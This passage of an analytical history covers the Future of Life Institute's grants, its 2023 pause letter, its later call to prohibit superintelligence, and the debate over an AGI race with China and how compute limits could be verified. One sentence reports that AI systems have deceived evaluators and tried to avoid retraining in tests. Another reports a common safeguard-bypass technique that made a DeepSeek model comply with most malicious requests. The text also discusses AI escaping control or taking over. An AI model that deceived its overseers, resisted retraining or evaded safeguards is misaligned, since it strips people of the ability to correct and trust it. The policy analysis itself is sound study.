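FLI's next call, in the autumn of 2022, was for research on the consequences of nuclear war rather than on AI. Russia's invasion of Ukraine had revived fears of such a war, and FLI offered at least $3 million. Typical awards were to be $100,000 to $500,000 for up to three years. In August, FLI had given its annual Future of Life Award to eight people for discovering nuclear winter or bringing it to the world's attention.

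Nuclear winter is a long global cooling that could follow a nuclear war. Burning cities would send soot into the stratosphere, where rain cannot wash it out and it would block sunlight for years. Crops would then fail far from the fighting. How bad this would be depends on what burns, how much smoke rises and how high, how the climate reacts, and how well farmers adapt. FLI wanted research on all of these factors but excluded research on ways of preventing or reducing the harm.

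A panel first screened short letters of intent, and FLI invited some applicants to submit full proposals for confidential review by outside experts. Reviewers were to rank proposals by expected impact per dollar, to encourage tight budgets. The Future of Life Institute's *Nuclear War Research* also explains that every grant in this programme went through FLI's donor-advised fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. FLI recommended each grant, and the foundation checked the recipient and paid.

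FLI funded ten projects, and together they cover most of the chain from targets to food:

- **Targets.** One researcher planned to complete a list of military targets in NATO countries, Russia and Russia's allies, then compare the effects of striking those targets with the effects of striking cities. Another project would build open software for designing war scenarios, with a version for the public.
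- **Fires and smoke.** One team would adapt a wildfire model to cities, to estimate how much smoke a burning city gives off and how high it rises. Another would add substances that earlier studies left out. In forest fires, for example, organic particles can outweigh soot by more than ten to one.
- **Climate and ozone.** A project using a British climate model would simulate an all-out war between the US and Russia, a war between India and Pakistan, and smaller conflicts in eastern Europe with as few as ten Hiroshima-sized warheads. Another would study whether chlorine and bromine from burning plastics and insulation could destroy much of the ozone layer. A third would estimate the damage that the extra ultraviolet light would do to crops, wild plants and plankton.
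- **Food.** Three teams would refine estimates of lost harvests. One of them had recently estimated that more than 2 billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion after one between the US and Russia.

Those estimates came from one climate model, one crop model and one fishery model, so one purpose of the new grants was to see whether other models gave similar results. The estimates could be too low or too high. Most crop models were built to study warming and drought, and one team expected them to understate the damage from frost and waterlogged soil. Another team pointed out that earlier studies had not fully considered how far farmers could adapt, such as by changing crops or sowing dates, which might reduce the losses.

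One project description from the Future of Life Institute (2023) is dated 22 May 2023, so FLI had probably chosen the winners by then. FLI planned for funding to start around September 2023, so a three-year project that began on time would not have ended until autumn 2026. FLI lists no publications from the projects on its page for the call.

The full cost of the university research on nuclear war is uncertain. Besides the money in its donor-advised fund, FLI gave $619,861 for this research through CAF America, a charity that passes American donations on to organisations abroad. Its $2.47 million grant to the Silicon Valley Community Foundation in 2024 also funded some of the research, along with four unrelated recipients.

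### Grants to chosen organisations

FLI also made institutional grants outside these calls. One of the largest was $1 million for the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. It funded a five-year post for a new director, Matthew Connelly, who started in July 2023. The centre's best-known papers of 2022 included one on extreme climate change and one on preparing for huge volcanic eruptions, according to FLI's *2022 Grants*. The centre also advised governments on pandemics, nuclear risk and AI.

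FLI gave the Foresight Institute $1 million for Existential Hope, a project that connects people and organisations working towards good long-term futures. It gave $450,000 to the AI Policy Hub at Berkeley, which trains graduate students in AI policy and puts them in touch with policymakers. It also gave $170,000 to Hollywood, Health & Society, a programme at the University of Southern California that advises screenwriters. FLI wanted the programme to cover nuclear weapons, irresponsible uses of AI such as autonomous weapons, and futures in which people use AI well.

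FLI's own contests that year had a similar theme. A few months before it called for an AI pause, FLI offered $100,000 in prizes for detailed visions of a good world in 2045. The rules required that world to have strong AI and no major wars.

The $1.1 million grant to Wise Ancestors, the biodiversity project, followed a pilot that FLI had funded the year before, according to FLI's *2021 Grants*. FLI's 2021 tax return lists no such recipient, so the pilot money may also have come through the donor-advised fund.

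### Early work on the EU's AI Act

FLI describes its 2021 grant of $120,000 to The Future Society as "general support" on its website, while Kindora lists its purpose as advocacy around the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission had proposed the law in April 2021.

FLI itself also lobbied on the law. It opened a Brussels office in mid-2021, and in August it sent the Commission recommendations on general-purpose AI, systems such as GPT-3 that can do many tasks. The Commission's draft regulated AI mainly by its intended use, an approach that works for a program that screens job applicants but not for a model with thousands of possible uses. Slovenia, which held the EU's rotating presidency in the second half of 2021, proposed excluding general-purpose systems from the law. FLI kept lobbying, and in May 2022 the French presidency proposed requirements for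 developers of these systems. The European Parliament included such requirements in the version it passed in June 2023.

FLI claims an "instrumental role" in this change, and outsiders also thought it effective. NEWS.am, relaying a Politico report, said FLI's team of three had influenced some of the most disputed parts of the law, at times in opposition to Google and Microsoft. Kai Zenner, an adviser to a member of the Parliament, called FLI's staff "rather pragmatic", with legal and technical expertise, though sometimes "a bit too worried about technology". The team also appealed to European fears of American and Chinese dominance in technology, even though FLI wanted countries to stop treating technology as a contest.

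Staff for EU advocacy took up about 10% of FLI's $4.4 million operating budget in 2022, and staff for US advocacy another 5%. So FLI wanted binding rules for developers of the most general AI systems well before its pause letter of March 2023. The rules it wanted covered building and selling these systems, and FLI was not yet asking anyone to stop training them.

### The Nya Dagbladet case

In 2022 FLI came close to funding a foundation set up by the editors of Nya Dagbladet, a far-right Swedish website. Expo, a Swedish anti-racist foundation and magazine, first reported this on 13 January 2023. It described the site as pro-Nazi and reported that the site had published Holocaust revisionism. Before Sweden's 2022 election, one of the site's editors had urged readers to vote for the Nordic Resistance Movement, a violent neo-Nazi group.

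Expo had found a letter, signed by Tegmark as FLI's president, in the files of the Swedish authority that registers foundations. In it, FLI promised $100,000 once the new foundation was registered, which happened on 20 October. When Expo asked about the grant in December, Tegmark replied, "We have not approved grants to any person or organization in Scandinavia." Expo then showed him the letter, and he stopped answering. FLI later explained that his mother had died on the day Expo first wrote to him.

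In its *Statement on a controversial rejected grant proposal* (2023), FLI said that it told the foundation in August that it intended to make a grant, then investigated further and rejected the proposal in November, about a month before Expo contacted it. FLI is the only source for the November date. It never sent a binding agreement and paid nothing. FLI also condemned racism and antisemitism and said that it would never knowingly support such a group.

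The proposal was for a media project on FLI's subjects. FLI said that it was willing to fund outlets across the political spectrum to reach more readers, and that it had thought Nya Dagbladet was a right-of-centre site critical of the establishment. It had noticed that the site opposed stationing nuclear weapons in Sweden. FLI blamed its mistake partly on the site, which it said played down its extremism, and partly on public debate in which people use such labels so loosely that FLI had learned to doubt them. But Expo's examples were published articles, which a reader of Swedish, such as Tegmark, who is Swedish, could have found without much trouble.

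Tegmark's brother, the journalist Per Shapiro, had written for the site. FLI denied nepotism, saying that the site had never paid Shapiro and that the proposal included no money for him. Shapiro declined to tell Expo whether he had been involved in contacts between the site and FLI. FLI did not explain in its statement how it received the proposal, although its 2021 programme had ruled out unsolicited applications.

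The case caused a long argument among effective altruists, who were close to FLI's work. In the EA Forum thread *FLI FAQ on the rejected grant proposal controversy*, an employee of the Centre for Effective Altruism, writing in a personal capacity, doubted that FLI's process had worked as intended, because due diligence at that late stage usually covers formalities, such as whether the funder can legally pay the recipient. A funder that regularly withdrew promised money would also cause applicants a great deal of trouble. Others thought the first critics owed FLI an apology for assuming bad motives. Shakeel Hashim, the centre's head of communications, apologised for demanding an answer within hours, but still found it worrying that the proposal had got so far.

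FLI largely conceded the point about its process and admitted that its first check had been "insufficient". It promised more internal review and, in some cases, external review. It also promised to look into the staff and history of organisations it did not know well before advancing their proposals. The fellowships and the nuclear grants already had outside reviewers, but this proposal had no comparable safeguard at first. Tegmark, who signed the letter, was also one of three members of FLI's grants team.

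### The grants by group

The table groups the grants from these two years, including the nuclear projects that FLI chose in 2023 under its 2022 call. Some of the groupings are debatable, since the Cambridge centre also studies AI and Existential Hope concerns technology in general.

| Group | Grants | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Technical safety | First class of Buterin fellows | Up to about $1.3 million in stipends, plus tuition and research costs |
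| Governance | Berkeley's AI Policy Hub, The Future Society | $570,000 |
| Public engagement | Foresight Institute, Hollywood, Health & Society | $1.17 million |
| Other risks | Nuclear war research, Wise Ancestors, the Cambridge centre | At least $5.1 million |
| Related organisations | Lightcone Foundation, Future of Life Foundation, Improve the News | About $193.8 million |

The last row assumes that FLI made its second grant to Improve the News in 2022. The table omits the $10 million that FLI sent to the Silicon Valley Community Foundation in 2021, because that money may have funded some of the grants above. It also omits roughly $181 million from 2022 whose recipients are not identified here, which is more than 20 times the total of the first four rows.

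Among the grants that can be identified, most of the money to outside organisations was for risks other than AI. The Future Society's $120,000 was the only grant for advocacy on a binding AI law, and no grant funded work to slow or stop AI development.

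## The pause letter and the argument against an AGI race with China

In late March 2023 FLI called for a slowdown in AI development for the first time, in an open letter titled *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The letter asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It said the pause should be "public and verifiable" and include every major developer. It also called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2023).

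FLI's main complaint was competition. Its letter, reproduced in EMSNow's *Open Letter from Technologists with Plea to Pause AI Training*, cited the Asilomar principles and described an "out-of-control race to develop and deploy ever more powerful digital minds". FLI wanted companies to use the six-month pause to agree on how to proceed more safely. They could keep selling their existing systems and doing most kinds of AI research, according to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023).

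FLI's staff wrote the letter after consulting the prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several nonprofits. Bengio signed it (Mila, *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*). Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 early signatories, including Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and the heads of the AI companies Stability AI and Conjecture. Within days FLI claimed that over 1,800 chief executives and 1,500 professors had signed. Some early signatures were false because the letter leaked before FLI had a reliable way to check them.

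No laboratory paused. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in April that the company was not training GPT-5, but OpenAI had set that schedule itself. Musk announced a new AI company, xAI, in July. FLI pointed to two other effects, neither of which stopped anyone from training a larger model: UNESCO had used the letter to press its member states on AI ethics, and an American advocacy group had asked the Federal Trade Commission that same week to stop new GPT releases.

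### Objections to the pause

One objection was that nobody could enforce a pause, or even say what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant before a system existed. FLI replied that the total computation used in training is a good proxy for a system's power, so a pause could apply above some threshold. This answers the problem of definition fairly well, but FLI set no threshold in the letter and named nobody to check compliance, a gap much like the one Dan Weld had found in the Asilomar principle on weapons. FLI also thought the laboratories would privately welcome a pause, since each was under pressure from the others. If so, each needed some assurance that its competitors had stopped too.

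Critics also warned that other countries would catch up. FLI replied that six months was too short for anyone to catch up, and that nobody "wins" by building a powerful system that may be uncontrollable. The first reply works only for a short pause. FLI now wants a prohibition with no end date, so it has to rely on the second.

Others thought that talk of future AI distracted from present harms, such as discrimination and misinformation. FLI denied that people had to choose between the two, citing its support for the EU's AI Act and for American action against misleading claims about AI. A related criticism is that such warnings advertise the industry's products. The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* argues more broadly that the promise of imminent AGI makes the industry's present course seem inevitable and essential to American dominance. FLI answered in 2023 that it might be wrong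 about AGI, but that the consequences would be profound if it was right. That is a reason to prepare for AGI, but it does not show that a pause is the best preparation.

FLI's precedent was the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA, where scientists who had halted some experiments agreed on rules for resuming them. The episode shows that researchers can stop voluntarily, but it is a weaker guide to whether they would stop under competition, because those scientists were mostly academics and did not have billions of dollars at stake.

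### Why Tegmark calls it a suicide race

A year and a half later, FLI's chair set out the argument about rivals in full. Tegmark (2024), in *The Hopium Wars*, attacked what Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls the "entente" strategy. Amodei had proposed that a coalition of democracies build powerful AI quickly and keep advanced chips from its adversaries. The coalition would use its military superiority as a stick and a share of AI's benefits as a carrot, until even its opponents found it better to stop competing. Tegmark took "scaling quickly" to mean racing to AGI. His argument against it has five steps:

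1. If the US and its allies race to build AGI, China will race too, and both will cut corners on safety.
2. Developers are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it or how to align it, which means giving it goals that match people's interests.
3. AGI that nobody controls would take power from every government, including the one whose companies built it.
4. The American and Chinese governments both want to stay in power.
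5. Each therefore has a selfish reason to stop its own companies from building AGI until someone can show how to control it.

Tegmark argues that a race to AGI between the US and China is a "suicide race", in which both lose as soon as either builds AGI, and not an arms race, which leaves the winner better off than the loser. He expects each country to adopt national safety standards in its own interest, as both did for drugs and aircraft, and the two to harmonise them only later. They would then have a shared interest in pressing other countries to follow, so that companies could not move somewhere with weaker rules.

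In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) reaches the same conclusion with an argument that holds even if AGI can be controlled. He writes that the views are his own, though compatible with FLI's official position. He argues that if one country were about to get AGI it could control, its rivals would see a threat to their survival and might sabotage training runs, attack chip factories or go to war. An AGI that no one could control would threaten everyone. Aguirre concludes that a continued race can end only in catastrophic conflict or in victory for the AI.

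This second route seems weaker. The US had the only nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 but did not attack the Soviet Union to stop it from building its own, and the Soviet Union did not attack first. Aguirre would answer that AGI might arrive too fast for rivals to adjust and might confer a permanent advantage. That makes war more likely than in the 1940s, but far from certain.

Whether self-interest alone is enough to support Tegmark's argument depends on how likely the winner is to keep control of its AGI. In an example with invented numbers, a country gains 10 points if it builds AGI first and controls it, loses 10 if its rival does so, and loses 100 if anyone builds AGI and loses control of it. If both countries stop, each scores zero.

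If control is impossible, a country loses 100 points whether it races or stops while its rival goes ahead, so it gives up nothing by stopping alone. This is Tegmark's suicide race. But if the winner has a 90% chance of keeping control, a country can expect to lose 19 points by stopping alone and 10 in an even race. Both countries would still prefer that both stopped, but neither would want to stop alone, so they would need an agreement that each could check. If racing itself lowered the chance of control from 90% to 80%, the expected loss from racing would rise to 20, making it slightly worse than the loss of 19 from stopping alone.

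Tegmark's claim that states will restrict AGI purely out of self-interest therefore holds only if their leaders believe either that control is very unlikely or that haste makes it much less likely. Aguirre offers the end of the Cold War as a precedent. He argues that the superpowers agreed to large cuts in their arsenals once both understood that nuclear winter would ruin even a country that struck first and met no retaliation. But they reached those agreements after decades of building weapons, and they kept thousands of them.

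Evidence that AGI is dangerous may also come late. A comment under *On the Adolescence of Technology*, a review of Amodei's January 2026 essay, describes a scenario in which early systems are mostly aligned and only their successors turn against their makers. In that case, nobody could prove the danger without first building a dangerous system.

### Specialised tools and AGI

Tegmark and Aguirre both favour "tool AI" and do not want to stop AI in general. Tegmark defines tool AI as AI that people can control and that helps them accomplish specific goals. His examples include medical research, self-driving cars and today's military systems. He expects tools to deliver almost everything people want from AI, and thinks any benefits that only AGI could bring are worth waiting a couple of decades for.

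Aguirre reserves the term AGI for systems that are strong in autonomy, generality and intelligence, because such systems could replace people outright and would be the hardest to control. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is highly intelligent at one task but neither general nor autonomous, and it needed about a hundred-thousandth of the computation that went into GPT-4. A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow. GPT-4 is general, but Aguirre rates it weak in autonomy and intelligence.

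His proposed rules get stricter as a system combines more of the properties. In the table, a "safety case" means a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk stays below an agreed level.

| System | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|
| Weak in all three properties | No requirement | No requirement |
| Strong in one | No requirement | Possibly a safety case, depending on the risk and use |
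| Strong in two | Registration with a national authority | An approved safety case and independent audits |
| Strong in all three | Official approval of a safety and security plan | A safety case that guarantees limits on the risk, plus an off-switch that nobody can remove |
| Above either of two computing caps | Prohibited | Prohibited |

The fourth row requires guarantees that nobody can yet give, though it does not ban AGI by name. Aguirre would also make developers of AGI strictly liable for any harm it causes, so victims would not have to prove negligence. In the worst cases, executives could face criminal penalties. Developers of weaker, narrower or more passive systems could apply for ordinary liability instead, which would give companies a financial reason to build tools.

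The three properties, however, tend to grow together. Aguirre admits that a very capable general system may be easy to turn into an autonomous one, and companies have been working hard to do so. Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that by June 2026 AI models were writing most of the code at major AI companies. A coding agent that works for hours without supervision is useful largely because it combines the properties Aguirre wants to keep apart. Keeping them apart might now restrict some of the industry's best-selling products, which makes it harder to promise that people would lose little by doing so.

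### Aguirre's caps on computing power

Because autonomy and generality are hard to measure, Aguirre also proposes limits on computation, which is easier to count. He measures it in FLOP, single arithmetic operations on numbers with a decimal point. Developers would have to report any model that took more than 10^25 FLOP to train or that runs at more than 10^18 FLOP per second. Governments would prohibit training above 10^27 FLOP and running a system at more than 10^20 FLOP per second. The speed limit matters because a system that thinks much faster than people is harder to supervise, even if its training stayed under the cap.

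Aguirre estimates that 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips perform roughly 10^18 FLOP per second, so the cap on running speed would allow about 100,000 of them. Working at full speed, they would reach the training cap of 10^27 FLOP in 10^7 seconds, or just under four months. No system trained by March 2025 had exceeded that total, so the training cap would have stopped only later ones.

A fixed cap on computation limits AI capabilities less as methods improve. Aguirre cites a study which found that image recognition needed 2.5 times less computation each year for the same performance. If general AI improved at that rate, after three years a developer could do with 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP what had once taken 10^27. The authorities would have to lower the cap about sixteenfold to hold capabilities where they were. Aguirre would let an international agency lower the cap, or raise it if developers could prove their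 systems safe, but he concedes that computation could eventually become a poor measure of danger.

Under his plan, the US president would first ask companies, on grounds of national security, to stop any training run above the cap, and would press other countries to do the same. The US could lift its pause if those countries refused. Within about a year, the US would require large training runs to be registered and AI chips to have security features. The US, China and other countries that make advanced chips would then negotiate a treaty and set up an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Members would deny advanced chips to countries that stayed out.

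Tegmark and Aguirre both appeal to national self-interest, but Aguirre's plan fits a situation where each country would stop only if the other did. He does not ask the US to stop even if China continues.

### The case for a lead by democracies

Amodei has long worried about races too, but he draws the opposite lesson. In an interview with ChinaTalk, he said that if the US and China were neck and neck at every stage, nothing would stop either from pushing the technology forward. On this view, a clear lead lets the leader be careful.

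Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that if Chinese laboratories are close behind, American companies will feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments will hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. Anthropic thinks the US and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if they tightened chip controls and stopped Chinese companies from copying American models through distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. The lead in May 2026 was perhaps several months. Anthropic cautions that calling the competition a "race" can wrongly suggest a finish line, and expects a long contest.

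Amodei also cares which country leads in AI. Dictators have always needed large numbers of people to watch and punish everyone else, and those people can refuse. AI could do the work without them, which might make a dictatorship permanent. Anthropic points to Xinjiang, where Chinese security agencies already use facial recognition and mass collection of biometric data. Amodei adds that a country three years behind in AI might be as outmatched in war as medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. If that is right, democracies could lose their freedom by stopping while China continued, even if every AI system stayed under human control.

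Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a related case in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He considered AGI by 2027 strikingly plausible and expected it to speed up AI research so much that superintelligence would soon follow. He argued that whoever had superintelligence first could gain a decisive military advantage, so he wanted the US government to take charge of the work and protect it from Chinese spies. He also thought a large lead would make development safer, because a country two years ahead, rather than two months, could use some of that time to work on alignment at the most dangerous stage. Once the American lead was clear, he argued, the US could offer China a share of the benefits in return for dropping out of the race.

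Amodei and Aschenbrenner agree that AI could take over, as Tegmark notes, but they expect to avoid it. They plan to go fast early so that they can go slowly later. This answers Tegmark's charge that the strategy ignores the danger. Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast-coming changes* describes the same balance in Amodei's January essay, where he urges democracies to outpace autocracies but to move carefully enough to avoid catastrophe.

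The weak point is the promise to slow down later. A lead over China does not end the race among American companies, which would still fear one another. Amodei told ChinaTalk that three to five of them were at or near the frontier, compared with one in China. In 2026 he proposes to address this with regulation under which outside experts would have to test the most powerful models for four kinds of danger, including loss of control, and the government could block a release. He accepts that stricter measures may become necessary, perhaps soon, if AI comes to resemble material for nuclear weapons more than aircraft. Anthropic gains commercially from controls that hold back Chinese competitors, which is a reason to check its evidence closely but does not make the argument wrong.

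Anthropic has also said that it could accept a pause under certain conditions. According to analysts at Fudan University in Shanghai, it wants leading laboratories in several countries to stop together, with effective verification, and thinks one company stopping alone would achieve much less. The analysts note that both the US and China would have to take part. The dispute with FLI is therefore largely about whether to set limits before or after securing a lead. Tegmark and Aguirre want limits first, while Anthropic expects to negotiate better with a lead.

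### Whether anyone can align AGI in time

Tegmark's main evidence that alignment will come too late is the lack of a plan for it. He challenged anyone who disagreed to publish one for the kind of AGI he expects, which combines language models with memory, tools and other software. He thinks most current work trains models not to say bad things but does little to keep them from having harmful goals. Aguirre adds that AI systems have deceived their evaluators and tried to avoid retraining in tests.

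Aguirre also argues that controlling superintelligence is close to impossible in principle, likening it to a fern trying to run General Motors. He cites Ashby's law of requisite variety, a result from control theory. Roughly, a controller needs at least as many possible responses as there are disturbances it must correct. But the requirement is looser for someone who wants to exclude only a few outcomes. For example, a person who cannot follow everything a system does might still be able to keep it from reaching the internet. Aguirre acknowledges that the formal results are not conclusive, and he hopes that mathematicians can one day prove that some AI systems will obey certain limits.

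The companies' main hope is to have each generation of AI help align the next. Aguirre thinks small errors would build up along the way, until the final system barely reflected what people first asked for. His prediction is plausible, but researchers might find ways to catch the errors at each step.

Amodei has not shown that alignment will succeed, but his case does not require certainty that it will. One reader of Tegmark's essay suggested that the real disagreement is over which disaster is more likely, and guessed that Amodei puts the risk of catastrophe from AI at 5% to 25% but the risk of permanent dictatorship, if nobody acts to prevent it, at 50% to 75%. Competing could be reasonable for someone with those estimates, but not for someone who thinks loss of control is almost certain. The available evidence on alignment counts against confidence that developers will have reliable control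 within a few years, but it does not settle which of these two views is right.

### Whether states could verify a limit

Aguirre makes a stronger case on verification. Only ASML makes the machines needed to produce advanced AI chips, TSMC makes most of the chips, and a few companies, such as Nvidia, design them. Modern phones already contain hardware that accepts only approved software and lets an owner lock a stolen device remotely. AI chips could use similar features to report how much computation they do, block connections to unapproved chips, or stop working unless someone renews their licence. A licence could require signatures from several parties, so that the US and China each had a veto.

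A monitoring station could also check roughly where a chip is by sending it a coded message and timing the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a chip whose reply arrives within two milliseconds must be within 300 kilometres of the station.

A project to exceed the training cap would be hard to hide for now, because it would need something like 100,000 advanced chips for months, drawing more than 100 megawatts of electricity. But better methods would shrink such a project every year, and chips already in use may lack some of the security features. Many governments would also suspect that an American company had built a back door into its chips.

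Export controls reduce China's computing power, but they also push China to make its own chips, which inspectors could not monitor through Nvidia's hardware. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei, China's leading chip designer, would produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. At those levels, a treaty that relied on monitoring foreign chips would still cover most of the computing power available in China, but it could fail if Chinese production caught up.

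Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, proposed a broader agreement led by the US and China. It would limit the scale of training and restrict dangerous research, which would help with the problem of better methods. But counting chips is much easier than finding out what a few researchers are working on. Verification looks feasible for large training runs over the next few years, but much less feasible for a ban meant to last decades.

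### What Chinese policy shows

Tegmark offers little evidence about China. He infers from its rulers' wish to stay in power that they would restrict AGI, and Aguirre likewise notes that losing control to AI would mean the end of Communist Party rule. Some evidence supports this inference. China signed the Bletchley Declaration, a 2023 statement by 28 countries and the EU on the risks of advanced AI. A year later Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Party also tightly controls what chatbots may say in public. But none of these measures limits how powerful Chinese companies may make their AI systems.

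Anthropic presents evidence on the other side. Beijing has spent tens of billions of dollars on AI and chips, and its military wants AI to help it overtake American forces. By 2025, only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results. In tests by a US government centre, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common technique for getting round safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. Chinese companies also often release models for anyone to download, which lets users remove the safeguards.

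These figures show that Chinese laboratories have taken less care over misuse. They are weaker evidence of whether Beijing would accept a limit on AGI if Washington did too, because how laboratories handle safety during a race is a poor guide to what a government would sign to end it. In early 2026, according to Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up*, China reportedly let three of its largest technology companies buy Nvidia's H200 chips, so it was still willing to depend on American hardware to keep up.

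Beijing also has reasons to doubt American restraint. In 2024 a US congressional commission recommended a Manhattan Project-scale effort to build AGI first. Aguirre thinks it would barely speed up American companies, which already have all the money they can use, but would provoke China into copying it. On June 12, 2026, the day after Amodei published his essay on policy, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign users' access to two of its most advanced models, according to Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026).

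Chinese policy so far is consistent with both theories. A government that feared losing control but feared American dominance more would behave much as China has. Nobody will know whether China would accept a verified limit until another major power offers one, and the United States has not publicly done so.

### From a six-month pause to a prohibition

On October 22, 2025, FLI launched the Statement on Superintelligence (Bloomberg Government, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). Its signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until there is "strong public buy-in".

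The new demand is narrower than the pause letter, since it leaves companies free to train models far beyond GPT-4, and even to build AGI, as long as they stop short of superintelligence. But it is also much stronger, because it has no end date and the signatories would have it lifted only once scientists and the public agreed. Russell, who signed, said it was not a ban "in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. That is hard to reconcile with the word "prohibition", although the conditions do allow it to end.

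It is also unclear what the prohibition would cover. FLI's announcement of the statement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at "most cognitive tasks". The statement's introduction, quoted in Zvi's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, sets a higher bar, requiring AI to significantly outperform all humans on "essentially all" such tasks. A regulator would need to know which definition applied and how to tell before training whether a system would meet it. Aguirre's caps on computation are one answer, but the statement does not include them.

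FLI assembled a far more varied group of signatories than in 2023. It included Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the most cited AI researchers, along with five Nobel laureates, Prince Harry, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* called it the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety, and reported over 50,000 signatures.

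In a national poll that FLI released at the same time, 64% of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, 73% wanted robust regulation, and 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development. Tegmark summarized this as "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". The poll does not show that, because the 95% who did not support unregulated development include people who are unsure and people who would be content with safety tests. The relevant figure for a prohibition is 64%, which is still a clear majority.

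The statement also sharpened FLI's differences with other people who worry about AI. Tegmark has written that the AI safety community is splitting into two camps. *Which side of the AI safety community are you in*, which quotes him, describes one camp as wanting to race to superintelligence "safely". It concludes with dismay that most of the effective altruism movement belongs to that camp. The movement includes some of FLI's earliest institutional funders.

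FLI now runs a project to promote a global AI agreement, arguing that the risks of advanced AI will cross borders whoever builds it. In its 2025 advice on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, FLI also asked for mandatory off-switches and a ban on training systems that could escape human control. It favoured export controls on advanced AI models as well.

FLI therefore supports some export controls, as Anthropic does, but for a different purpose. Anthropic wants them to keep democracies ahead of China. Aguirre would impose them on any country that refused to join a treaty, and would give members, including China if it joined, access to chips and technical help. He also lists current American chip controls among the tensions that could make a crisis over AGI more dangerous. Instead of a Manhattan Project, he proposes that the US fund secure chips, software that programmers can prove safe,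 and AI tools for science.

No treaty limited the development of AGI or superintelligence as of early December 2026. Some governments do want a treaty on autonomous weapons, and FLI has supported one since the 2010s. Ministers and UN officials called for negotiations to begin in November on a binding agreement at a September 2026 forum in New York, which FLI co-sponsored with six governments and several international bodies.

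## Grants on global institutions and concentrated power, 2023–2024

FLI published its pause letter in March 2023, but none of the 16 institutional grants it lists for that year has a pause as its stated purpose. More than half of the money paid for AI safety research. In 2024 FLI began funding work on how countries might govern AGI together, through small open calls and a fellowship on US-China relations.

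FLI made the case for a pause mainly through its own staff. It spent $5.4 million on outreach and policy work in 2023, including work on nuclear war and autonomous weapons, according to its *2023 Annual Report* (2025). This work included *Artificial Escalation*, a short film in which AI runs part of the nuclear command systems and American, Chinese and Taiwanese commanders cannot keep up with a crisis.

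### Who chose the 2023 grants

The 16 grants came to $8.6 million. The largest was $1,858,000 for FAR AI, which does safety research that is too big for universities and unprofitable for companies. The second largest was $1,401,000 for a team at the Alignment Research Center that was building tests of what advanced models can do. The team hoped that AI companies would base commitments on its measurements. Such commitments would let companies keep building while their models passed, whereas FLI had just asked all of them to stop. But the tests could also be useful during a pause, since a government that imposed one would need some way to decide when to end it.

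FLI did not choose most of these grants alone. Thirteen of them, worth $7.2 million, went to organisations that also won support in two 2023 rounds of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, in which FLI and Tallinn were joint funders. Six recommenders assessed the applicants in each round. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2023-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2023) describes the method, which works roughly like this:

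1. Each recommender estimates how much good an extra dollar would do at each applicant, depending on how much the applicant already has.
2. The funders decide how far to defer to each recommender.
3. A program lets the recommenders take turns, each sending some money to the applicants where they think it would do the most good.
4. The recommenders discuss the result and revise their estimates, and the funders can make final changes.

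An applicant that excites one recommender can therefore do better than one that all six mildly like.

FLI followed the recommendations closely. It gave $481,000 for work with the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, which is the recommended $631,000 minus the $150,000 that the Survival and Flourishing Fund had already awarded. The fund lists FLI's four second-round grants separately, and the amounts all match those in FLI's annual report. So in 2023 FLI's directors mostly decided which recommenders to trust, and the choice of recipients is weaker evidence of their own strategy than it first appears.

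The second round's results also include three small grants to people campaigning for a halt: $88,900 for an "AI Moratorium Movement", $30,000 for work on an AGI moratorium and $20,000 for the campaign group PauseAI. Tallinn paid for all three through a parallel programme, Lightspeed Grants, and FLI gave them nothing. The lack of FLI money may not reflect its view of the campaigns, because the organisers settled Lightspeed's grants first and tried not to overfund anyone.

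Most of the $8.6 million probably came from a donor-advised fund, because FLI's accounts leave only about $0.6 million for all its other grants in 2023 after the probable transfers to Lightcone and Improve the News. However, FLI may have paid some of the money in other years.

### Three smaller grants from 2023

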